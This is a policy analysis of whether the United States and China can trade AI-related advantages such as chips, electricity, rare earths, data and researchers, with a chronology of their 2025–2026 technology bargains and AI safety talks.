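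These measurements change two of the earlier calculations about a deal. In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch's national shares imply that China has about 14% of American compute. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, Chinese research would run at about 37% of the American pace. A cheater would then catch up in roughly eight months instead of 12, and cooperation would end within the first eight months of a pause instead of lasting almost 19. National shares are a crude guide to the compute two rival laboratories could use, but the correction clearly shortens the time available.

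On Epoch's projections, access to the newest American chips should become more useful to China until at least 2028, because Chinese alternatives will fall further behind in performance. That weakens the case for selling early. Waiting doesn't guarantee better terms, though, because Beijing has capped purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers, and it may offer less than American chips are worth if it wants to do without them.

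## Measuring power, manufacturing, data and talent

A government can only trade what it can hand over or withhold, and electricity, data and researchers are harder to hand over or withhold than minerals. This makes China's spare electricity harder to trade for American chips than it looks.

### Generation and spare capacity

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That was 5% more than the year before, an increase equal to a constant 57 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. China's statistics bureau reports slower growth. It counted 9.7 trillion kilowatt-hours generated, up 2.2%, equal to an extra 24 gigawatts, according to Sxcoal's *China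 Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026). The bureau probably leaves out small producers such as households with rooftop panels.

China's generating capacity grew by 16.1% to 3,890 gigawatts (Mysteel, *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts*, 2026), so the country added about 540 gigawatts in a year. The United States added 53 gigawatts and planned to add a record 86 in 2026 (Modern Power Systems, 2026).

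The ten-to-one ratio for 2025 overstates China's lead. Carbon Brief (2026) implies that wind and solar made up about 80% of the capacity China added. If solar panels average 15% of their rated output over a year and wind turbines 25%, those 435 gigawatts of capacity deliver an average of about 77 gigawatts. Thermal capacity, which is mostly coal and can run at night, grew by roughly another 85 gigawatts. The American figures also overstate output, since half of the capacity planned for 2026 is solar and some of the rest is batteries, which store power without producing any.

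For data centres, the more useful number is the reserve margin, the capacity a grid has beyond its peak demand. American grids typically aim for at least 15%. The analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China's margin has never dropped below 80–100%, and that data centres there help to absorb an oversupply of power. But coal plants can run short of fuel and dams can run short of water, so a grid with spare capacity can still have shortages, as China's did several times in 2021 and 2022.

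Goldman Sachs has a more cautious estimate. In Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025), the bank expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres should need. It expects almost every American grid to lack critical spare capacity by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026).

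China can't send its surplus electricity across the Pacific, but it could sell computing that runs on it. A data centre in Inner Mongolia can run AI models for users in Ohio, since the text it sends back is easy to transmit. American companies could also put their own chips in China, though the US government is very unlikely to allow it. The United States buys no electricity from China, so China can't cut off the supply. China's influence over American electricity comes from the equipment it exports.

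### Does electricity limit American data centres?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes, without trying to prove it, that electricity is the most binding constraint on American compute. Company leaders agree, though they have an interest in saying so because they want faster permits. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, which is about a tenth of American electricity use if the data centres run constantly.

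The shortage is mainly of grid connections. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median new power plant waited less than 20 months to join the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Before connecting a plant, the grid operator has to simulate its effect on power flows and work out which lines need upgrading. Operators process requests in the order they arrive, and developers withdrew 72% of those they had submitted since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue.

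The wait to connect new power plants to the grid may have stopped growing. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives a median wait of five years for projects in the queue in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that plants entering service in early 2026 had waited 4.8 years, down from 5.5.

Data centres wait in a separate queue. In October 2025, developers were asking to connect data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Many of these requests are speculative, and some developers apply in several places for one project, so the total is a poor measure of how much they will build.

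However, grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours and stand partly idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of capacity on the Texas grid went unused half the time. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025), a blog post, argues that the existing American system can power massive additions of data centres. This is more plausible for data centres that can cut their demand or switch to batteries at the peak.

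Companies can also make their own electricity. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s. It installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site, enough for about 300,000.

The American buildout has not stalled so far. The Carnegie Endowment says American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but considers the lead fragile because grid limits and permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Electricity constraints seem to be delaying American compute and making it more expensive rather than capping it.

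### Minerals and components

Rare earths are the Chinese asset most like a bargaining chip in the ordinary sense, because customs officers can stop a shipment at the port. Magnets account for about 95% of their consumption by value, and data centres use magnets in disk drives and cooling fans. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives China's share at each stage of production and estimates how far existing producers elsewhere, including their planned expansions, could meet demand outside China in 2035:

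| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of other countries' 2035 demand that existing producers outside China can meet | Further expansion needed outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% | 2 times |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% | 4 times |
| Magnets | 94% | well below 20% | 6 times |

China is strongest in manufacturing. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China first in the production of 39 minerals but finds that its shares of world reserves are much smaller, at 20% to 52%. Other countries could in principle build their own factories, and a few have started. New American projects and higher Malaysian output cut the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining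 investment* (2026). That share should fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule.

That is slow for an industry that needs fairly little money. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, while Carnegie expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. The obstacles are machinery and experience. Buyers outside China can wait several years for equipment, and only one supplier there makes the machines for a key step in strengthening magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost. According to IEA figures, refineries outside the leading country cost about 50% more to run on average, so a new refinery can fail even after someone has paid to build it.

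In the meantime, China can do a lot of damage. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the controls China announced in October 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. The estimate counts the value of every product that depends on the materials, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast of losses. But it explains why such a small trade matters so much in negotiations.

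Buyers could weaken the threat well before they replace Chinese factories. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed rare-earth imports would cost all countries outside China around $200 million a year to maintain. But most of the stockpile would have to come from China, which can limit export licences to what buyers need immediately. Buyers can also easily afford higher prices, since tripling the price of rare earths adds just 0.1% to the cost of a car. And they can learn to use less. Japan cut its total demand by 30% after China's export controls of 2010.

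China's share of gallium is higher still, but it gives China less leverage over American buyers. Gallium goes into chips for high-performance computers and into laser diodes. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that China makes 99% of the primary metal. The United States used about 19 tonnes in 2025, worth some $11 million at import prices. China banned gallium exports to the United States for most of that year, but American imports more than doubled, at a price about 30% higher. Much of the metal probably came from China through third countries. If restarted, factories in countries such as Germany and Kazakhstan could make an estimated 100 tonnes a year, five times American use, though the metal would still need to be purified. Losing Chinese gallium worldwide would cause serious trouble for a while, but a ban on exports to one country is less effective because the metal can reach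 it through others.

Batteries matter more for the comparison with chips, because American grids use them to store solar power for the evening. Texas had almost no battery storage in 2020 and 8.6 gigawatts in October 2025. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and only a handful of suppliers outside China make the equipment for processing battery-grade graphite. Cathodes are another essential battery part, and the cathode factories planned outside China could handle only about a third of the lithium expected from new mines there.

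Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, depend less on China for their materials. Copper accounts for 10–15% of their price, and China has about half of the world's copper smelting capacity, but the metal has many other suppliers. Servers are harder to assign to one country, because a machine assembled in Mexico may contain a Taiwanese processor and Chinese power supplies. Beijing could withhold the parts made in China but would find it harder to stop factories in other countries from replacing them.

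### Data

China is supposed to have more data because over a billion people are online there, its factories record physical work, and the state can order companies to share what they hold. The number of people online is a weaker advantage than it sounds, because language models mostly need good text and code, not the purchase records that help shops recommend products. The public web has far more English than Chinese, and American technology companies also have huge collections of data. Factory data could be worth more, particularly for the robots that Kyle Chan describes, though a recording of one machine doesn't necessarily help to train another.

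State access has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a government that can order companies to pool their data can also make them remove the parts it dislikes. Developers in China have to register their models and test them for political compliance, and Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* reports that they privately complain about the effect on performance.

Data is also awkward to sell. A buyer can't judge a collection without looking at it, and once the buyer has a copy, it doesn't need to pay again. The seller can't take the copy back if the deal collapses. A government can forbid companies to send data abroad, but the ban is hard to enforce once a copy has left the country.

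Developers can also use models to generate data, which turns a lead in chips into a lead in data. At the rates assumed earlier for running a model, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to generate 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model for training its successor. Much of this data would be repetitive or wrong, so developers prefer problems whose answers a program can check. Generated data is a poorer substitute for records of the physical world, because a simulation can omit details that affect whether a robot drops an object.

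The Chinese data that foreigners would find hardest to copy may concern industrial processes rather than AI training. Producers outside China lack measurements for separating rare earths and the practical knowledge needed to make magnets to industrial specifications. Beijing can withhold that expertise more easily than text, because much of it is in engineers' heads.

### Researchers

A large share of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and many of them then went to work in the United States. R. David Edelman counted the United States' ability to attract them among its advantages. This migration makes AI talent hard to divide by nationality, since the same person may have been educated in China and work for an American laboratory.

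The United States and China have already bargained over student visas. In AmCham China's *Escalate or Stabilize?*, John Larkin, a former US export control official in Beijing, describes how Washington revoked the visas of Chinese students in 2025 during a dispute over an earlier trade deal. At talks in London that June, Washington agreed to welcome Chinese students again and to ease controls on chips and chip-design software, and China promised to license rare earths for American companies.

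Counting the visas as an American concession is a little odd, because the United States may gain more from them than China does. If 100 students come to the United States and 80 stay to work there, the country gains 80 researchers. If most of the students instead go home after learning how American laboratories work, China gains more. Washington can make it easier or harder to stay, and Beijing can offer good jobs to those who return, but neither government controls the outcome because the researchers choose where to work.

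Beijing could also restrict travel by its best researchers, which would keep some of them from moving to American companies. It can't do much about those who have already left, and a travel ban might persuade others to leave early. So the governments can bargain over visa and travel rules, but a promise to deliver a hundred good engineers would be worthless. If a deal on researchers fails, a government can cancel their visas, but they will keep what they have learned.

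### How much power is a chip worth?

Electricity and chips are easier to compare, since the same data centre needs both, but the comparison requires an estimate of how much power a chip uses. The earlier estimate for a training cluster implies about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of servers and cooling. Dividing the 30 gigawatts of the world's AI data centres by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI's finding that graphics processors use about 40% of a data centre's power implies 1.75 kilowatts for an H100, whose rated draw is 0.7 kilowatts. So 1.4 kilowatts may be slightly low, but it is close enough for this comparison.

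At 1.4 kilowatts, a chip uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose it costs $30,000 and lasts four years. Its annual cost depends on the price of electricity as follows:

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Chip per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $370 | $7,500 | $7,870 |
| 6 cents | $740 | $7,500 | $8,240 |
| 18 cents | $2,210 | $7,500 | $9,710 |

Halving an electricity price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour cuts the combined cost of a chip and its power by less than 5%, so cheap Chinese power can make up for only a small difference in chips. For a chip that draws 1.75 kilowatts, the saving is about 5.5%. The costs in the table also explain why xAI used turbines. An idle chip wastes $625 of its value each month, nearly as much as a year's electricity at 6 cents. A company with chips in a warehouse would do better to pay three times the normal price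 for power than to wait a year for a grid connection.

Having enough power matters far more than having cheap power. Roughly, a country's usable compute is:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips × performance per chip) and (available power ÷ power per unit of performance)

Extra power helps only if a country has more chips than it can power, and China doesn't. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China would need about 2.5 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Even at three times that power, they would need only 7.6 gigawatts, while China's electricity consumption grew by 57 gigawatts in 2025 alone. Another 100 gigawatts of power stations would not let Chinese laboratories train a larger model.

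Extra power can offset the poor energy efficiency of Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system, runs at about 300 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) and draws around 560 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which was on sale at the same time, runs at about 180 petaflops and draws around 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. The gap may be wider for newer chips. Epoch AI says that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's chips would use 2.7 to 3.8 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's.

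Such a power penalty might make an American data centre unworkable, because it would need two or three times the grid connection, but a Chinese one can draw the extra power and run the chips. This doesn't save money, since electricity in China would have to cost less than 2.6 cents for Huawei's system to match the energy bill of Nvidia's at 6 cents. A translated analysis by Weijin Research in ruima describes China's problem as turning electricity into compute, and more power stations can't solve that while Huawei is short of memory for its chips.

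In the United States, power rather than chips could become the limit on computing capacity. Suppose American companies have chips that need 50 gigawatts in 2028 but can power only 40. A fifth of the chips would sit idle. The rest would still amount to about 29 million H100-equivalents, 16 times what China had at home at the end of 2025. China's stock will have grown by 2028, but on these numbers a serious American power shortage would shrink the lead without coming close to reversing it.

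Idle chips make a trade tempting. The three million H200s in the sale that the Council on Foreign Relations considered would need about 4.2 gigawatts of power. China could supply that with one or two months of power growth at its 2025 rate. If the same chips had to wait a year for power in the United States, their owners would waste $22.5 billion.

But Washington has options besides leaving chips in a warehouse or running them in China. Powering three million chips privately at 18 cents would cost only about $4.4 billion a year more than using grid power at 6 cents. Carnegie notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, although Brookings expects data rules and copyright disputes to complicate training abroad. At the prices in the table, an American negotiator should therefore concede no more than about $1,500 per chip per year for access to Chinese electricity,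 as long as companies can get turbines, which already have long waiting lists.

China could help more by selling the United States batteries and transformers, which would relieve an American shortage and let grids connect data centres sooner. Beijing could supply this equipment or withhold it. American officials would worry about sabotage, though. Brookings describes repeated discoveries of "kill switch" capabilities in critical American infrastructure. Washington blames China for them, which Beijing denies. Because of this suspicion, the United States may prefer to wait longer for transformers from elsewhere.

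## The record of US–China technology bargains in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, Washington and Beijing have repeatedly restricted goods they can withhold from each other, mainly chips and minerals, and then eased some of the restrictions in negotiations. In late 2026 they also set up talks on the risks of AI. These episodes are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether the two countries can trade their advantages. They are hard to interpret because officials rarely say in public that one concession was made in exchange for another, and two steps taken in the same week may be unrelated.

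### Minerals for software, and perhaps for chips

In April 2025 China began to require licenses for exports of several rare earths. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, and describes the licensing as retaliation for American chip controls. The timing suggests it was at least as much a response to tariffs, since China acted two days after President Trump announced steep new ones. News that Washington had stopped sales of Nvidia's weakened H20 chip broke later that month, so the licensing can't have been a reply to that ban, though both restrictions ended up in the same negotiation.

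A first truce, agreed in Geneva in May, soon faltered because American officials thought China was releasing minerals too slowly. Washington then told the main suppliers of chip-design software, which engineers need to lay out circuits, to stop selling to China. The June deal in London that John Larkin describes was meant to settle the dispute, and Washington lifted the software ban in early July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly said that the United States would ease its controls in exchange for Chinese rare earths, so at least the American government officially linked the two.

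In exchange for the minerals, the United States had lifted a restriction that was only about five weeks old. China had no more access to software than it had in March 2025. American buyers were slightly worse off, because they now depended on Chinese licenses for minerals they had previously bought without licenses.

The link between minerals and the H20 is less clear. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales to China, and Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both connected the decision to the minerals talks. They had a political reason to do so, because critics considered the sales a gift to China, and presenting them as a trade for magnets made them easier to defend. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales, a payment from American companies rather than from China.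 Chinese authorities then urged companies not to buy the H20, which suggests that Beijing valued the concession less than Washington had assumed.

### The Busan truce

The next round began in late September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any company at least half owned by those already listed. This "affiliates rule" would have cut many more Chinese firms off from American technology. On 9 October, China announced the sweeping rare-earth controls whose potential damage the IEA later estimated.

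Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China would also issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium and other minerals, according to NCC Washington Report's *President Trump Announces Trade and Economic Deal with China* (2025). The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for one year, according to Docnova's *United States China Trade Deal 2025 Fact Sheet*. It also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. China's other commitments included dropping its investigations of American chip companies and buying 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.

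The White House published all of this as one deal, so the link between the two sets of export controls is official. But nobody can work out what either control was worth, because the deal also covered tariffs, soybeans and a crackdown on fentanyl ingredients. The negotiators didn't need to know, because both sides could return to where they had been by suspending measures that were only a few weeks old.

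The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) overstated the deal when it claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. China suspended the October controls but didn't repeal them, and Beijing can still withdraw a general license.

After Busan, China also suspended, until 27 November 2026, its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's growing restrictions on chips, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Washington kept most of those restrictions, so on the published terms China suspended its retaliation in exchange for tariff relief and the suspension of a different US rule.

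According to Fortune's *Trump meeting with Xi but China suggests trade deal isn't done* (2025), Trump said that he had discussed chip sales with Xi and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some. His remarks did not amount to a commitment by either side.

### An offer with few takers

In December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump offered China the H200, a chip that American rules had always barred from sale to Chinese buyers. Neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. The offer may have helped to keep China exporting minerals, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

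The Korea Times reports that Beijing at first resisted efforts by Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to get the H200 into China, then allowed capped purchases. The delay left Nvidia with excess stock and a $400 million charge. In November 2026 Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, which he considered many years behind.

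China may have been short of compute even though orders for the H200 were weak. Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, as Tencent did with Nvidia's B200s in Japan, so permission to import an older chip was worth less to them. The government and the companies may also have valued that permission differently. A Chinese laboratory short of chips would probably have bought more H200s, while officials who wanted customers for Huawei had reason to stop it. In the chips-for-minerals example, access was worth 7 to China. That figure has to reflect how much Chinese leaders value access, and the H200 case suggests they may value it little even when laboratories are desperate for chips.

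### Beijing in May, Washington in September

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They limited the board to "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets this limit as a way to bargain over farm products and energy while leaving advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room".

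The American fact sheet on the summit mentioned rare earths, but China's main account didn't name them. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) also finds that the two governments differed on what would happen next to China's controls. The rare earths commitment is weak evidence of a bargain because only the United States, which would receive it, described it.

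In a forum on the website DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang said the summit achieved almost nothing on science and technology. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Events in September partly supported the Fudan view.

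On 20 September, before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks on AI safety in New York. The two governments agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to start a regular dialogue on AI risks. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both sides made the same kind of commitment, and neither publicly offered a separate concession in exchange.

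By the American account, the two sides did not discuss chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended the New York meeting, said nobody had raised export controls there. The Korea Times reports that he also said the American side had excluded all export controls "that are national security issues" from that week's trade talks. China's list of eight results from the summit included the AI dialogue but not export controls.

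This was a change from May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. Former Biden officials told reporters that the Chinese side had tied progress on safety to removing chip controls. Kyle Chan finds the silence about chip controls in 2026 "especially strange", because Xi regularly raised them with President Biden. He thinks China has become more confident that it can make its own chips.

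Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gives a different explanation in the same article. He says neither government would admit to progress on chips, because critics at home would attack anything that looked like a concession. He also thinks Beijing probably sought assurances against new controls. If he is right, the two sides may have discussed chips in September and kept the subject out of their public statements.

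The leaders also extended the Busan truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Bessent announced the extension as Xi arrived, and China's embassy had no immediate comment, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026).

### The rule of 16 November

Less than two months later, Washington restricted what had been China's best legal source of advanced compute. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips in other countries, effective three days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department's earlier guidance had treated computing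 as a service outside its export rules.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Tencent's cluster in Japan is about 50 times the limit. Chinese companies can't easily avoid the limit by splitting work between data centres, because linked data centres count as one.

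The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. But it repeals a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing and removes a control on exporting AI model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The restriction's main effect on bargaining is that the US government can now withhold rented compute. It can refuse a license, grant one, or offer one in return for something. The restriction may also make the H200 more attractive to China. If H200 orders rise once the rentals stop, that would be evidence that orders were low because companies had better options abroad.

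But it isn't clear that anyone in Washington meant the rule as a bargaining chip. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called this a smear. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said the best American chips were "simply not for sale". The Commerce Department's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bessent's Treasury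 was therefore behind both the AI talks and the new restriction.

Beijing responded the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

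The quarrel suggests that the two governments never agreed on what the Busan truce covered. Triolo had warned in September that Chinese officials regard any new American control as a violation of the truce. Greer maintained that national-security controls were not up for negotiation. Both governments could sign a truce that left this question open, but it can't settle a dispute over chips while they disagree about whether it restricts new controls.

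### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the talks were friendly and lasted about an hour. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that neither those talks nor a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin produced a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

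Bessent returned with one result on AI. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. China's published account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The passage Rediff quotes doesn't mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

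Under the understanding, the two sides limit themselves only very lightly. Both militaries have their own reasons to keep officers in charge of major attacks, so the promise may not change what either of them does. It also doesn't define "major", and a human who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds arguably counts as involved.

China didn't immediately carry out its threat over the chip rule. On 24 November it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban from 27 November to 27 January. China had adopted the ban in retaliation for chip controls, so it would have been an obvious measure to bring back. Beijing may have wanted to protect the truce or save the ban for later.

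Six days later China announced that exports of some advanced robots would require licences from 29 December. The rules cover, for example, legged robots that weigh at least 80 kilograms or can run at 20 kilometres an hour, but most finished humanoids appear to be exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the move as tit-for-tat for restrictions Washington placed on foreign robots in July. Chan told AP that it is part of a broader effort to control technologies in which China leads. The licensing requirement could be the threatened countermeasure, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

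By early December relations had worsened. The United States had announced plans for new 20% tariffs, said it might double them if talks collapsed, and warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. China's commerce ministry replied with a list of complaints that included the chip rule, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

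The deadlines leave time for a bargain over the rule. The truce expires on 10 January, and the Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a license. Washington could soften the rule at any point before then without having to admit abandoning it.

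### What was traded for what

| Episode | American step | Chinese step | How the steps were linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Lifts the software ban, welcomes students | Licenses rare earths | Officially, by the United States |
| H20, July 2025 | Lets sales resume | Licenses rare earths | By American officials, after the fact |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule, cuts tariffs | Suspends mineral controls, buys soybeans | Officially, as one package |
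| H200, December 2025 | Allows sales for the first time | None announced | Only by inference from the timing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Agrees to an AI dialogue and incident channel | The same | Officially, as a joint step |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agrees to human control of military AI decisions | The same, in Bessent's account | Only in the American account |

This record supports the claim that the two countries can bargain over new restrictions, but it provides little evidence on whether China would make concessions for a lasting increase in its access to chips. In London and Busan, the two governments traded access for access, mostly by removing obstacles they had recently created. Those deals resemble ceasefires more than the exchanges in economic theory, where each side ends up with something it didn't have before. The H200 is the one case in which Washington offered China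 a better chip than any sold there before, and Washington got no visible concession in return.

Both deals also support the concern that such swaps reward governments for creating restrictions. An official in either capital could reasonably conclude that their government should impose new restrictions before a summit so that it has something to trade.

The record can also be read as showing that neither country has ever traded chips for limits on AI, and none of the published deals contradicts this. Chinese officials apparently asked for such a trade in Geneva in 2024 and didn't get it. But the AI commitments of 2026 consist of a dialogue, a way to report incidents and an understanding about military decisions. They require very little of either side, so there was little reason to exchange chips for them. Neither government has publicly offered to cap training runs or pause development, and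 nobody knows what China would want in return for doing so. The record can't show that trading chips for such limits is impossible, because no one seems to have tried it.

The third reading, that AI safety talks advance when negotiators keep chips out of them, rests mainly on a comparison of the Geneva meeting in 2024 with the New York meeting in 2026. Two meetings can't establish it. Between them the American president changed, Chinese chipmakers improved and AI became much more capable, and any of these could explain why the second meeting went better. The causation could also run the other way, if both governments wanted an AI dialogue by 2026 and left chips out to get one.

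Disputes over chips, however, evidently don't prevent the two countries' presidents from agreeing on a sensible principle that requires little of either side. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although Xi was still complaining about American export controls. The Shenzhen understanding likewise came three days after the announcement of a rule that China called coercion. These cases don't show whether such disputes would prevent an agreement that required inspections or slowed down either country's laboratories.

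The six cases in the table are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same two presidents were behind all of them, and each deal set the terms for the next, so they are closer to one long negotiation than to six separate experiments. The public record is also incomplete. If Triolo is right that both governments hide concessions on chips, the exchanges that would best test these readings are the least likely to appear in it.

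## What each side says about negotiating from an unequal position

The deals of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether either government would limit its own AI while the United States is ahead. Chinese strategists don't want to make permanent a lead that American officials want to keep. But people who have attended the talks say the gap matters less on some subjects.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024).

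People familiar with the talks say in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) that China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. Four attendees give a slightly milder account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, who co-led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

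Chinese officials seem to have been willing to discuss AI risk with the US in general terms, but not in detail without US concessions on chips, so "refused to discuss" is probably too strong. China's foreign ministry said the two sides had exchanged views on AI risks and that its officials had taken a firm stance against American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, writes in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the meeting produced no significant results but did identify risks that needed more work. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, in addition to the foreign ministry.

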